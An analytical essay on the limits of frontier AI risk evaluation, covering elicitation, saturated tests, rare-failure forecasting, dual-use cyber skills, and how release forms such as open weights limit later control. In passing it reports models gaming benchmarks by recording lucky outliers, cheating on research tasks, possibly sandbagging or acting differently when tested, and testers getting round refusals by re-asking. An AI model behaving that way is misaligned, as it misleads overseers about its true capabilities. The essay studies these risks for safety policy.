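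The most serious difficulty is that good examples may not exist for a model that is better than the people testing it. This was unlikely to be a problem for a model with 7 billion parameters, but Mythos Preview exceeds the top human thresholds on a suite of Anthropic's research tasks. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which *EvalDetectBench* (2026) sets out to measure.

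### When the tests run out

Anthropic reasoned that a model was unlikely to speed up AI research dramatically if it failed that research suite, whose tasks any competent AI researcher could do. Mythos Preview and the models just before it passed, so Anthropic says the suite no longer provides evidence that a model is below the danger level. The cybersecurity tests had the same problem. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 Cybench challenges in all ten attempts.

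Fewer tests can now rule abilities out, and Anthropic writes that its conclusions about capability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". For example, the company judged that Mythos Preview could not replace its own researchers or otherwise double the pace of AI progress. Its Responsible Scaling Officer made this decision, based mainly on what staff had seen while using the model for their daily work. Anthropic considers the decision well informed but admits that the reasons for it are hard to show to outsiders.

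Anthropic published some examples of the model's failures. When asked to make a program faster, an early version reran identical code many times to get a lucky measurement, then recorded the outlier as a new best. In another case, it made up a function that didn't exist. Anthropic doubts that better elicitation would generally fix failures like these. However, when it surveyed 18 of its staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have dropped if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model. On the published evidence, the survey seems too small to settle the question either way.

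Anthropic also tried to measure whether its models were improving faster, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so the error bars on its score are large. Anthropic attributes the speed-up to advances by human researchers, which it says it can't describe publicly. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

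Anthropic says that some mistakes, which came to light only late in the process, had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and overestimating how far it could trust their written reasoning when monitoring them. It isn't confident that it has found them all. One error it corrected was a bug that limited models' context (the text they can take into account at once) to 200,000 tokens, even if they could handle a million. It also found that it had marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong. Both errors made the models look weaker than they were, though neither is a deep problem, and fixing the context bug didn't change Anthropic's earlier conclusions.

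Trials with people are harder to saturate. In one, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail. People who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. This is better evidence about risk than a score on exam questions, but it is noisy, since only 12 people used Mythos Preview and 10 used Opus 4.6. Ten others who had used the older Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 errors, perhaps because they could spread their hours over four days instead of three. The trial still gives a lower bound on the risk, because someone who seriously wanted such a protocol could spend months on it.

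### Searching for unknown abilities

One way to look for capabilities that nobody thought to test is to have a model write the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist sees some of the tasks found so far and writes a new kind of task as a computer program, with instructions and a way to score the answer. It then compares the new task with the most similar existing ones and drops it if it isn't interestingly different. The subject attempts each remaining task several times. Consistent success is recorded as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

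With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and the interpretation of legal texts. Each task cost about ten cents. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to apply three simple changes to a sentence in the right order. People who checked the results considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less so on very difficult tasks. The automatic scores were slightly too high.

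A search like this could plausibly have found the recidivism task, but it can't show that nothing remains to be found. About 27% of proposals were new over the whole run, and the rate was still around 20% at the end. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist instead, it found 2,873 new tasks for the same GPT-4o, many of them stranger and more interdisciplinary. The number of abilities discovered depends a good deal on which model searches for them. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models.

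The experiments used models that are now old, and covered only tasks that the subject could answer in a single piece of text. The method also does little about poor elicitation. The subject gets little more than a chain-of-thought prompt, so a task may be logged as a weakness when the subject could have solved it with a better set-up. The scientist looks for interesting tasks in general, so a safety team would need to steer it towards harmful ones and bring in experts to judge the answers. Lu and colleagues present the method as an addition to existing safety tests, which seems right.

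### Outside testers, safety margins and monitoring

Outside testers ask different questions from the developer and use different methods. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government bodies, METR, Epoch AI and others. One group of testers found that it was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly secured sandbox. Another group gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But the testers had little time and could run only a limited number of experiments, so a failure in their tests is weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability than a failure after a long effort would be.

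Access matters as much as time. Greenblatt and colleagues note that prompting is less effective if the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. An outside tester who gets only that version may measure its refusals rather than its capabilities. Anthropic ran its own biology trials on a version of its model without these safeguards.

For a release decision, testers mainly need to elicit at least as much from a model as the people likely to misuse it would, not everything it could ever do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this criterion. The developer's policy listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but offered no evidence that the developer's efforts would match those of an actual attacker. If a developer plans to publish a model's parameters, the comparison has to include attackers who fine-tune it, which is why OpenAI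 trained a harmful version of gpt-oss before releasing the model.

A developer can also allow for what its tests miss by acting before a model reaches the level of capability the developer is worried about. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and was treated as having reached the danger threshold once it passed half of the tasks.

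Nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Suppose a developer considered a 300-fold speed-up on Anthropic's kernel task dangerous and set its alarm at 200-fold. Opus 4.6 with the standard software would have scored 190-fold and not set off the alarm, though it was capable of 427-fold. Several improvements can also add up. Davidson and colleagues found too little evidence to say by how much, but they suspect that each further improvement helps less. A buffer also becomes useless once the test saturates, because the scale has no room left for one.

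Developers can keep looking for missed abilities after they release a model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can see people's requests and the model's responses, and can restrict an account or a feature if someone finds a dangerous new use. Davidson and colleagues think this could reduce the need for large buffers and exhaustive testing. But monitoring may reveal a new ability only after someone has used it to do harm.

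*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that if a developer can't say how much others will get out of a model, limiting access is a rational hedge. It also proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds and describe the test conditions, so that others know what hasn't been tested. Developers who still control access should keep monitoring, but those who release open weights can't, so they have to do their elicitation before release.

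## Why does breadth of use make risk hard to bound?

Even a developer that found the best prompts, tools and budget for each of its tests would have tested only the tasks it thought of, and people would go on to use the model for others. Someone deciding whether a release is safe enough would like an upper bound on its risk, meaning a level of harm that it will almost certainly not exceed. The breadth of a general-purpose model's uses makes such a bound hard to get. The argument for this has four premises:

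1. The total risk of a release is the sum of the risks of everything people do with the model.
2. Users choose what to do with it, mostly after the release.
3. Developers test a finite sample of uses, and the results put only a lower bound on what the model can do.
4. A few rare uses may account for most of the harm.

If all four are true, testing alone gives no upper bound on the risk, even if the model is harmless in every use.

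### Adding up the uses

In symbols, the expected harm from a release is

Σ n × p × h,

where the sum runs over all the uses, n is how often people put the model to that use, p is the chance that doing so causes harm, and h is the size of the harm.

This sum leaves out interactions between uses. If a million savers ask a model where to put their money, each answer might be sensible, but giving all of them the same answer could move the market. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) call such risks structural. They expect model tests to reveal less about these risks, because they depend heavily on the society around the model.

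A very small number of uses can account for most of the total harm. Suppose people send a model a billion requests a year. In one request out of a thousand, it gives bad advice that costs the user $10, for a total of $10 million. In ten other requests, it helps a criminal do $100 million of damage, for a total of $1 billion. Those ten requests account for 99% of the harm. An assessor who examined a million requests at random would have about a 99% chance of missing all ten, and would then estimate the average harm at one cent per request instead of the true $1.01.

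I made up these numbers to show the effect, and many harms aren't this rare. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice to women than to men, the harm occurs in a great many conversations, so an ordinary sample will reveal it. But if a sample contains no disasters, we can't tell from it whether disasters are impossible or just rare.

Developers have some influence over how their models are used, since they can set terms of use, filter requests and close accounts. However, people who want to do harm adapt to these measures. Suppose there are 25 equally common ways to word a request so that a model helps with a cyberattack, and the developer finds and blocks 20 of them. Users who stumble on these wordings will get such help 80% less often, but an attacker who keeps trying will find one of the other five and can tell other attackers about it. Ganguli and colleagues observe that larger models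 tend to be harder to characterise, so this problem probably gets worse as models grow.

### What a clean test record shows

If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^3000. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and for any higher rate it is lower. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, after n tests without a failure, the developer can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

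| Tests without a failure | Failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | Below 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | Below 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A million bad poems may be tolerable, but even one set of working instructions for a weapon may be too many. No developer can run three billion careful tests to look for such a failure.

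Even these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use, and tests don't resemble use by someone who is deliberately searching for a harmful response. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's refusals. A developer who tries 3,000 wordings at random has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker whose program tries 50,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it.

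Ordinary software provides a real example. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. It describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. If those runs had been a random sample of what attackers would try, they would have implied a failure rate below about 1 in 1.7 million. Mythos Preview found the flaw when Anthropic used the model to look for vulnerabilities.

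Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why failure rates suit hardware better than software. Hardware parts fail at random, for example when radiation damages them, and engineers can measure how long a part typically lasts. Software failures are systematic because they come from design faults. How often a program fails therefore depends largely on how often the conditions that trigger a fault occur, and an attacker can create those conditions on purpose.

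### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same request may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Most tests would count that request as safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability that a request produces the harmful behaviour, which it calls the request's elicitation probability. It then uses these probabilities to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set would be to produce that behaviour.

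They found that −ln p roughly follows a power law in n, the same kind of formula as a scaling law, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst request among n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln p by about the same fraction. Suppose a developer finds that the worst request in 100 works 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the developer can multiply by 0.75 again to estimate −ln p for the worst request in 10,000.

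| Number of requests | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would very probably see no failures. But the forecast is that, among a million requests, one will produce a failure about once in 18 attempts.

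To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how four Claude models responded, then used small sets of requests to forecast the worst cases in larger sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their set-ups, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give a developer false confidence.

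The researchers also found that the total risk can be high even if each request is unlikely to succeed. For example, if 100,000 independent requests each have a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The experiments have important limits besides the age of the models. In most of them, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which is much easier to compute than the probability that it would produce any useful answer. They extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, whereas going from a thousand requests to a billion requires a factor of a million. They expect the method to work at that scale, but checking was too expensive. Their simulated attackers also didn't learn from failed attempts, and the requests in the small and large sets came from the same source.

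These forecasts partly solve the problem of finite samples. They help with a behaviour that the developer can name and recognise, among requests like those it already has, but not with a harm that nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues suggest also running them on live traffic, which would at least replace invented requests with real ones.

### What is lost without an operating domain

Engineers in other fields can't test everything either, but they usually start by specifying the conditions a system has to handle. An operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars, describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its maker might limit the domain to highways in clear weather. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements.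 As Khlaaf points out, they have no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles across all domains.

Within a defined domain, engineers can list the hazards, rate each by probability and severity, and decide how much risk is tolerable. If a hazard's risk exceeds that level, they add a safety function, such as an emergency brake, that must meet a set reliability standard.

Without a defined domain of use, engineers can't list every hazard. They can't give a definite failure rate, because it depends on the mix of conditions. They also can't set a single tolerable rate, since an error that hardly matters in a poem could kill someone if it occurs in a drug dose. Nor can they build a device that switches the system off when it leaves its domain. Khlaaf concludes that the sheer number of applications has made the risk of general models "intractable" to evaluate.

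In a narrow domain, the possible harm can be bounded without any testing. Suppose a shop's chatbot can issue refunds, and the shop's payment software limits them to $50 each and 1,000 a day. The shop can't lose more than $50,000 a day through refunds, however badly the model behaves. The bound comes from the payment software, so it would still hold if the shop switched to an untested model.

Khlaaf therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Each would describe the application, the people involved, the points where harm could arise, the groups that might suffer most and the assets at stake. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to assume that assessors must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

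This is good advice for a hospital or a bank, which can decide what its staff use a model for and block other uses. It is less useful for a model open to the public, because the developer can assess every intended use and still know little about unintended ones, as the case of AI Dungeon showed.

### Repair and attack take the same skill

Defining a domain is especially difficult when the same ability is useful for both good and bad purposes, which is called dual use. Finding flaws in software is the clearest case. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to locate it, work out what triggers it and judge how serious it is. An attacker needs the same information. The programmer then changes the code, while the attacker writes an exploit. But security researchers often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is serious.

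The finished repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what the programmer fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Google has found an AI tool built to turn security patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*).

A developer can't easily leave cybersecurity skills out of a model. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which is what most customers pay for. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute regards such skills as dual-use and thinks they could significantly strengthen defence.

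Whether a software flaw leads to harm depends on who finds it and how fast someone fixes it. In a May 2026 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had so far patched 75. That number was bound to rise because many reports were recent, but a patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them, and Anthropic warned that this creates new risks until repairs catch up.

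Signs of those risks had appeared by October. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe an unusually high number of serious security problems and incidents within a few weeks, and attribute them to AI that finds flaws and helps hackers exploit them. A count of incidents leaves out the attacks that AI-assisted repairs prevented, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

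A high score on a test of finding flaws therefore shows an assessor that the model can do something important, but not whether the result would be a large benefit or a large harm. That depends on whether defenders or attackers use the model first.

### Is it enough to bound the worst harms?

Developers may not need to bound the total risk from every use. They can observe common, minor harms after release and correct them, so before release they could concentrate on the few harms that would be catastrophic. Shevlane and colleagues take this approach. They define extreme risks as those that could, for instance, kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or cause comparable disruption to the social and political order. They list nine kinds of ability that could contribute to such risks, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation,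 in which a model copies itself and obtains the resources to keep running.

One rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that it uses those abilities harmfully on its own. The assessor then doesn't have to predict what users will choose to do.

This approach relies on threat models, which state who could cause which harm with a model and by what steps. A threat model can put an upper bound on an attack's chance of success, because an attack that requires several steps can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. Suppose an attacker has to design a virus, obtain materials, grow the virus and spread it. If the attacker has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing it even with the model's help, the whole plan has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, no matter how much the model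 helps with the other steps. Many plans probably have a hard step. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

I think this is the best reply to the argument from breadth, since it replaces an open-ended list of uses with a much shorter list of routes to disaster. But it bounds the risk only from the routes on the list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that a safeguard that blocks an essential step in a pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but that an assessor has to examine the alternatives before making claims about overall risk. Shevlane and colleagues accept that anticipating every route is difficult, especially with very capable models that might find creative ones. They call model evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and worry that people will trust it too much.

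Some of the nine abilities, such as long-term planning and persuasion, are also quite ordinary, and customers want them. As models improve, more of them will have most of the listed abilities, so the list will be less useful for separating dangerous models from safe ones.

The approach also requires testers to establish that a model can't help with the hardest step. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think this is possible in principle for misuse if the testers are better than attackers at getting dangerous abilities out of the model, because the attackers will then probably fail wherever the testers failed. But testers lose advantages such as fine-tuning if attackers obtain the model's parameters, and a hostile state might have more resources and expertise than the testers.

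Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests used in 2024 were missing important threats or abilities. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

They are more pessimistic about models that act on their own. Testers would have to bring out every ability the model could use, and the model might be better at using its abilities than testers are at finding them. It might also do badly on the tests on purpose, and testers can't fine-tune it on examples of attacks that no human has discovered.

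A safety buffer helps only if weaker "precursor" abilities appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two could appear together. If a single improvement in reasoning produced both, the developer would get no warning. They conclude that evaluations should not be the main basis for policy, and recommend also using outside audits, conservative limits, stronger security and continuous monitoring. They admit that they have no adequate answer to what would make AI systems safe.

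Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability seems right for everything a model could ever do with better tools and training, but it is too strong for a specified attacker with a specified budget. If well-equipped testers spend months on a task and fail, that is good evidence that an amateur with a week will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart's account of misuse relies on this kind of reasoning.

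### Is safety a property of the model at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a developer cannot settle whether a model is safe by examining it. With a few exceptions, they argue, the question has no answer until someone specifies the context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. A real colleague could send the same words. Only the file is malicious, and the model that writes the email is never given it. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. For this reason, they want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

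They make a similar point about biological weapons. Most questions a would-be attacker would ask are about biology in general, so a model guaranteed not to help would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering. They accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

This mostly supports the argument from breadth, because no test of the model alone can put an upper bound on harm that depends on facts the model doesn't have. The disagreement is about what to do next. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, so blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

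O'Keefe's position looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because a model's abilities can change how safe a given context is. Narayanan and Kapoor judged then that open models added little risk in automated detection of software flaws, given the defences and other tools that already existed. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that the best models of two years ago could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, whereas Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests. An office network that was reasonably safe from people with a 2024 model may not be safe from people with a 2026 model, even if the network hasn't changed.

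Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is still useful for deciding where to look for misuse. A single request for an email is almost no evidence of misuse. Hundreds of requests from one account for emails to the staff of one company are much stronger evidence, as is a real attack that investigators can trace back to the account. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that finding misuse afterwards is much easier than building a model that always recognises it.

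### Were computers and electricity any different?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that can't be used for bad things". Computers went on sale without anyone demanding an upper bound on the harm they could do, and the first power stations opened before anyone could have listed the uses of electricity. Societies dealt with the dangers as they appeared, through wiring rules, fuses, criminal law and antivirus software. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on work with Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and recommends that policymakers improve resilience and help the technology spread.

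The comparison shows that the lack of an upper bound on a technology's risk isn't enough reason to forbid it. That standard would have ruled out electricity, and probably the printing press. The comparison is weaker evidence that societies will adapt to AI in time.

A would-be attacker with a computer still needs to know how to attack, which used to limit how many people could do serious damage. Anthropic says that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws have all dropped dramatically with the latest models. If 1,000 people are able and willing to attack a hospital, and a model removes the need for skill, the pool of potential attackers grows from those 1,000 to everyone who is willing.

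AI's dangers can also change faster than those of electricity, which changed slowly enough for wiring rules to develop over decades. The change in cyber ability that the AI Security Institute describes took about two years, and maintainers of open-source software were already struggling with the reports from one unreleased model. Narayanan could still be right that most of AI's effects will take decades because companies and governments are slow to reorganise their work, but attackers don't have to wait for them to do so.

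### The benefits are open-ended too

Breadth of use makes a model's benefits just as hard to bound as its risks. The total benefit is also a sum over uses that people choose after the release. Tests cover only a sample of those uses, and a few rare ones may be worth more than all the rest. A developer that withholds a model therefore can't put an upper bound on the benefits lost.

Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the model also helped a bank in the programme stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A person listing the likely uses of a model that finds software flaws might easily have missed fraud prevention.

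This is a good objection to anyone who treats withholding as the option without risks. It doesn't follow that the unknown benefits and the unknown harms cancel out. A delay usually postpones benefits, while some harms are permanent. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $12 billion a year, so that holding it back for three months costs $3 billion. If the delay reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points, it is worth the cost. If it reduces the chance by less, it isn't. (This calculation counts only money, and some postponed benefits, such as a medical treatment, come too late for some people.)

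A developer will rarely know whether the reduction is 0.03 points or 3, so the decision rests on judgement as well as tests. It can improve that judgement by asking what would change during the delay. The reduction might be large if defenders would use the three months to repair their software. It would be smaller if another company were about to release a similar model, as Anthropic expected many to do. O'Keefe has argued that giving everyone a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defence, so wider access for defenders doesn't by itself justify release.

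## What does a release change, and can it be reversed?

A developer that has doubts about a model can choose an option between selling it to everyone and withholding it. For example, it can give access to fifty companies, or to everyone while filtering their requests. It can often reverse its decision later, but how far depends on the form of access. Meta could close an account on its chat service today, but it can't take back the copies of Llama 3.1 that people downloaded in 2024.

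### Six forms of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviews how developers released generative systems between 2018 and 2022 and orders the options from closed to open. Fully closed systems are first. Only the developer can use them, and outsiders may not even know they exist. They are followed by staged release, hosted access through a website or chat app, access through an API (a programming interface that lets a customer's software call the model), downloadable models, and fully open models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. The more open the release, the more thoroughly outsiders can study the system and the less control the developer has over what they do with it.

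Toby Shevlane had argued for the middle of this range a year earlier, in *Structured Access* (2022). People would use a model on computers that the developer controls, so they could benefit from it without being able to copy or modify it.

Solaiman's list mixes several questions, such as when people get a system ("staged") and how they reach it ("hosted"). Solaiman treats the choice between the public and a selected group separately. For a release decision, it is more useful to order the forms of release by how much control the developer gives up.

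| Form of access | Who can use the model | Which abilities they reach | What the developer can observe | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and the agents they run | All of them, often with few filters | All use, if it keeps logs and reads them | Everything except stolen copies |
| Named partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Most of them, on agreed terms | Requests and answers, unless the contract keeps them private | A partner's access, but not what the partner has learned |
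| Vetted users | People who pass a check of identity or purpose | More than the public gets, for example in security work | Requests, tied to a known person | Single accounts or features |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Whatever gets past the refusals and filters | Requests, but mostly through automated checks | Accounts, features or the whole model, but not answers already given |
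| Access that allows further training | Customers who supply their own training data | Also abilities that the new training adds or brings out | The training data and the use of the new version | The new version |
| Open weights | Anyone who can run the model or rent a copy | All of them, once someone removes the safeguards | Almost nothing on other people's computers | Nothing that people have downloaded |

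Observing is harder in practice than it looks in the table. Nobody can read the billions of messages that a popular chatbot receives each week, and a bank may refuse to let a supplier read its staff's requests. Developers also publish little of what they see, so outsiders can't tell how well the monitoring works. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and found them especially secretive about how people use their models after release and with what effects.

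Limiting a model to selected users doesn't always keep others out. Solaiman notes that approved users can share passwords or screens, or pass on the model's weights if they have them. In 2022, Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before a planned release of the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A developer can cut off a customer who shares a password, but can do little about a leaked file.

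Further training can undo a safeguard even when the model stays on the developer's computers. In that case, the developer can still inspect the training examples, test the new version and delete it if something is wrong. The developer can't do any of this once a customer has the parameters.

With open weights, users can choose whether to keep nearly all such safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filters and bans require control over access to the model. Refusal training stays in the model until someone reverses it, but AISI's testers didn't need to do that. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

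The developer can instead try to remove the ability itself. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. The model might have been better at hacking without this step, but it kept much of the skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks.

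### Available is not the same as usable

Solaiman later revised the scheme with a larger group. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a release only makes a model available, and that its effects depend on how easily people can use it. The paper considers resourcing (the hardware and money needed to run the model), technical usability (whether someone without training can operate it) and utility (for example, which languages and media it handles).

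Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B show why resourcing matters. Anyone could download the model, but running even a compressed version required at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000. A small imitation of DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. Usability can matter more than whether a model can be downloaded or what hardware it needs. People with no technical skill have used apps built on image generators to make fake sexual images of others, including children. A closed model with a good chat interface may reach more would-be criminals than an open one that needs a rack of servers.

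This is a useful correction to sorting models into "open" and "closed", but the cost barrier is now much lower. Attackers can rent a copy instead of buying chips. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro (which didn't get as far). The company that rents out the copy could watch for misuse, but a customer it bans can go to another company. And since the weights stay public, a model that is too expensive for most criminals to run this year may be affordable in two years, without any further decision by its developer.

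### The risks of a model that stays inside

Internal use is the easiest form of deployment to reverse, but it carries risks. Staff usually want the most capable version with the fewest restrictions, and they connect it to the company's own code and computers. A tendency that would be a nuisance in a chatbot can then do serious damage. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on some of Anthropic's research tasks. If an agent did the same while helping to train or test its successor, it could spoil the results the company would use for its next release decision.

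Someone could also steal the parameters, and the developer could then neither monitor how the thieves used the model nor stop them from using it. A company that postpones a release because a model is dangerous therefore has to protect it better than an ordinary product for as long as it keeps the model.

Solaiman notes that outsiders cannot study a fully closed system, and that keeping access within a few rich companies concentrates power in them. A company whose model can find flaws in everyone's software has an advantage over everyone, including its own government, even if it never abuses that advantage. Companies reportedly already keep some of their strongest models internal.

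### What withdrawal can't undo

Closing access to a hosted model stops future use, but attackers keep the exploits they have found and the data they have stolen. Customers may also have used the model's answers to train a smaller model that imitates it, which is called distillation. The smaller model can keep some of the original's ability after the original is withdrawn.

Withdrawing access to a model can still prevent much of the damage from a mistaken release. Suppose criminals use a hosted model to do $2 million of damage a day, and the developer notices after ten days and closes their accounts. The damage totals $20 million. If the weights are public, the same attacks might continue until the victims have repaired their systems. If that takes 270 days, the damage totals $540 million.

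A developer can always move from a closed form of access to a more open one, but it can't reliably move back once people have the weights. That is a good reason to begin with a form of access it can reverse, even if it intends to publish the weights later. Chinese companies have started to do this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights while it completed its safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

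But irreversibility is an advantage for many users. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep patients' records in the building, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. AISI also uses open weights for safety research that it couldn't do through a chat window. If a developer keeps the ability to withdraw a model, users don't get these benefits.

### Marginal risk

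Even an irreversible release may add little risk if people could already do the same things without it. This added risk is called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure for analysing it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps. Here are the steps with an invented example.

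1. Specify the threat model. Criminals use an open-weight model to break into clinics' computers and demand a ransom.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Without the model, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and get into 100 clinics.
3. Examine the existing defences. Half of those clinics have good backups and recover quickly, so there are 50 serious attacks a year.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk. Trials suggest that the model would save criminals enough work for them to make 1,600 attempts. At the same success rates, there would be 80 serious attacks, so the marginal risk is 30.
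5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. If clinics could stop half of the extra attacks by installing updates faster, 15 would remain.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. If criminals might make anywhere from 1,100 to 3,000 attempts, the release could add between 5 and 100 serious attacks before clinics improve their defences.

Of the 80 attacks on clinics, 30 were due to the model, and criminals would have carried out the other 50 without it.

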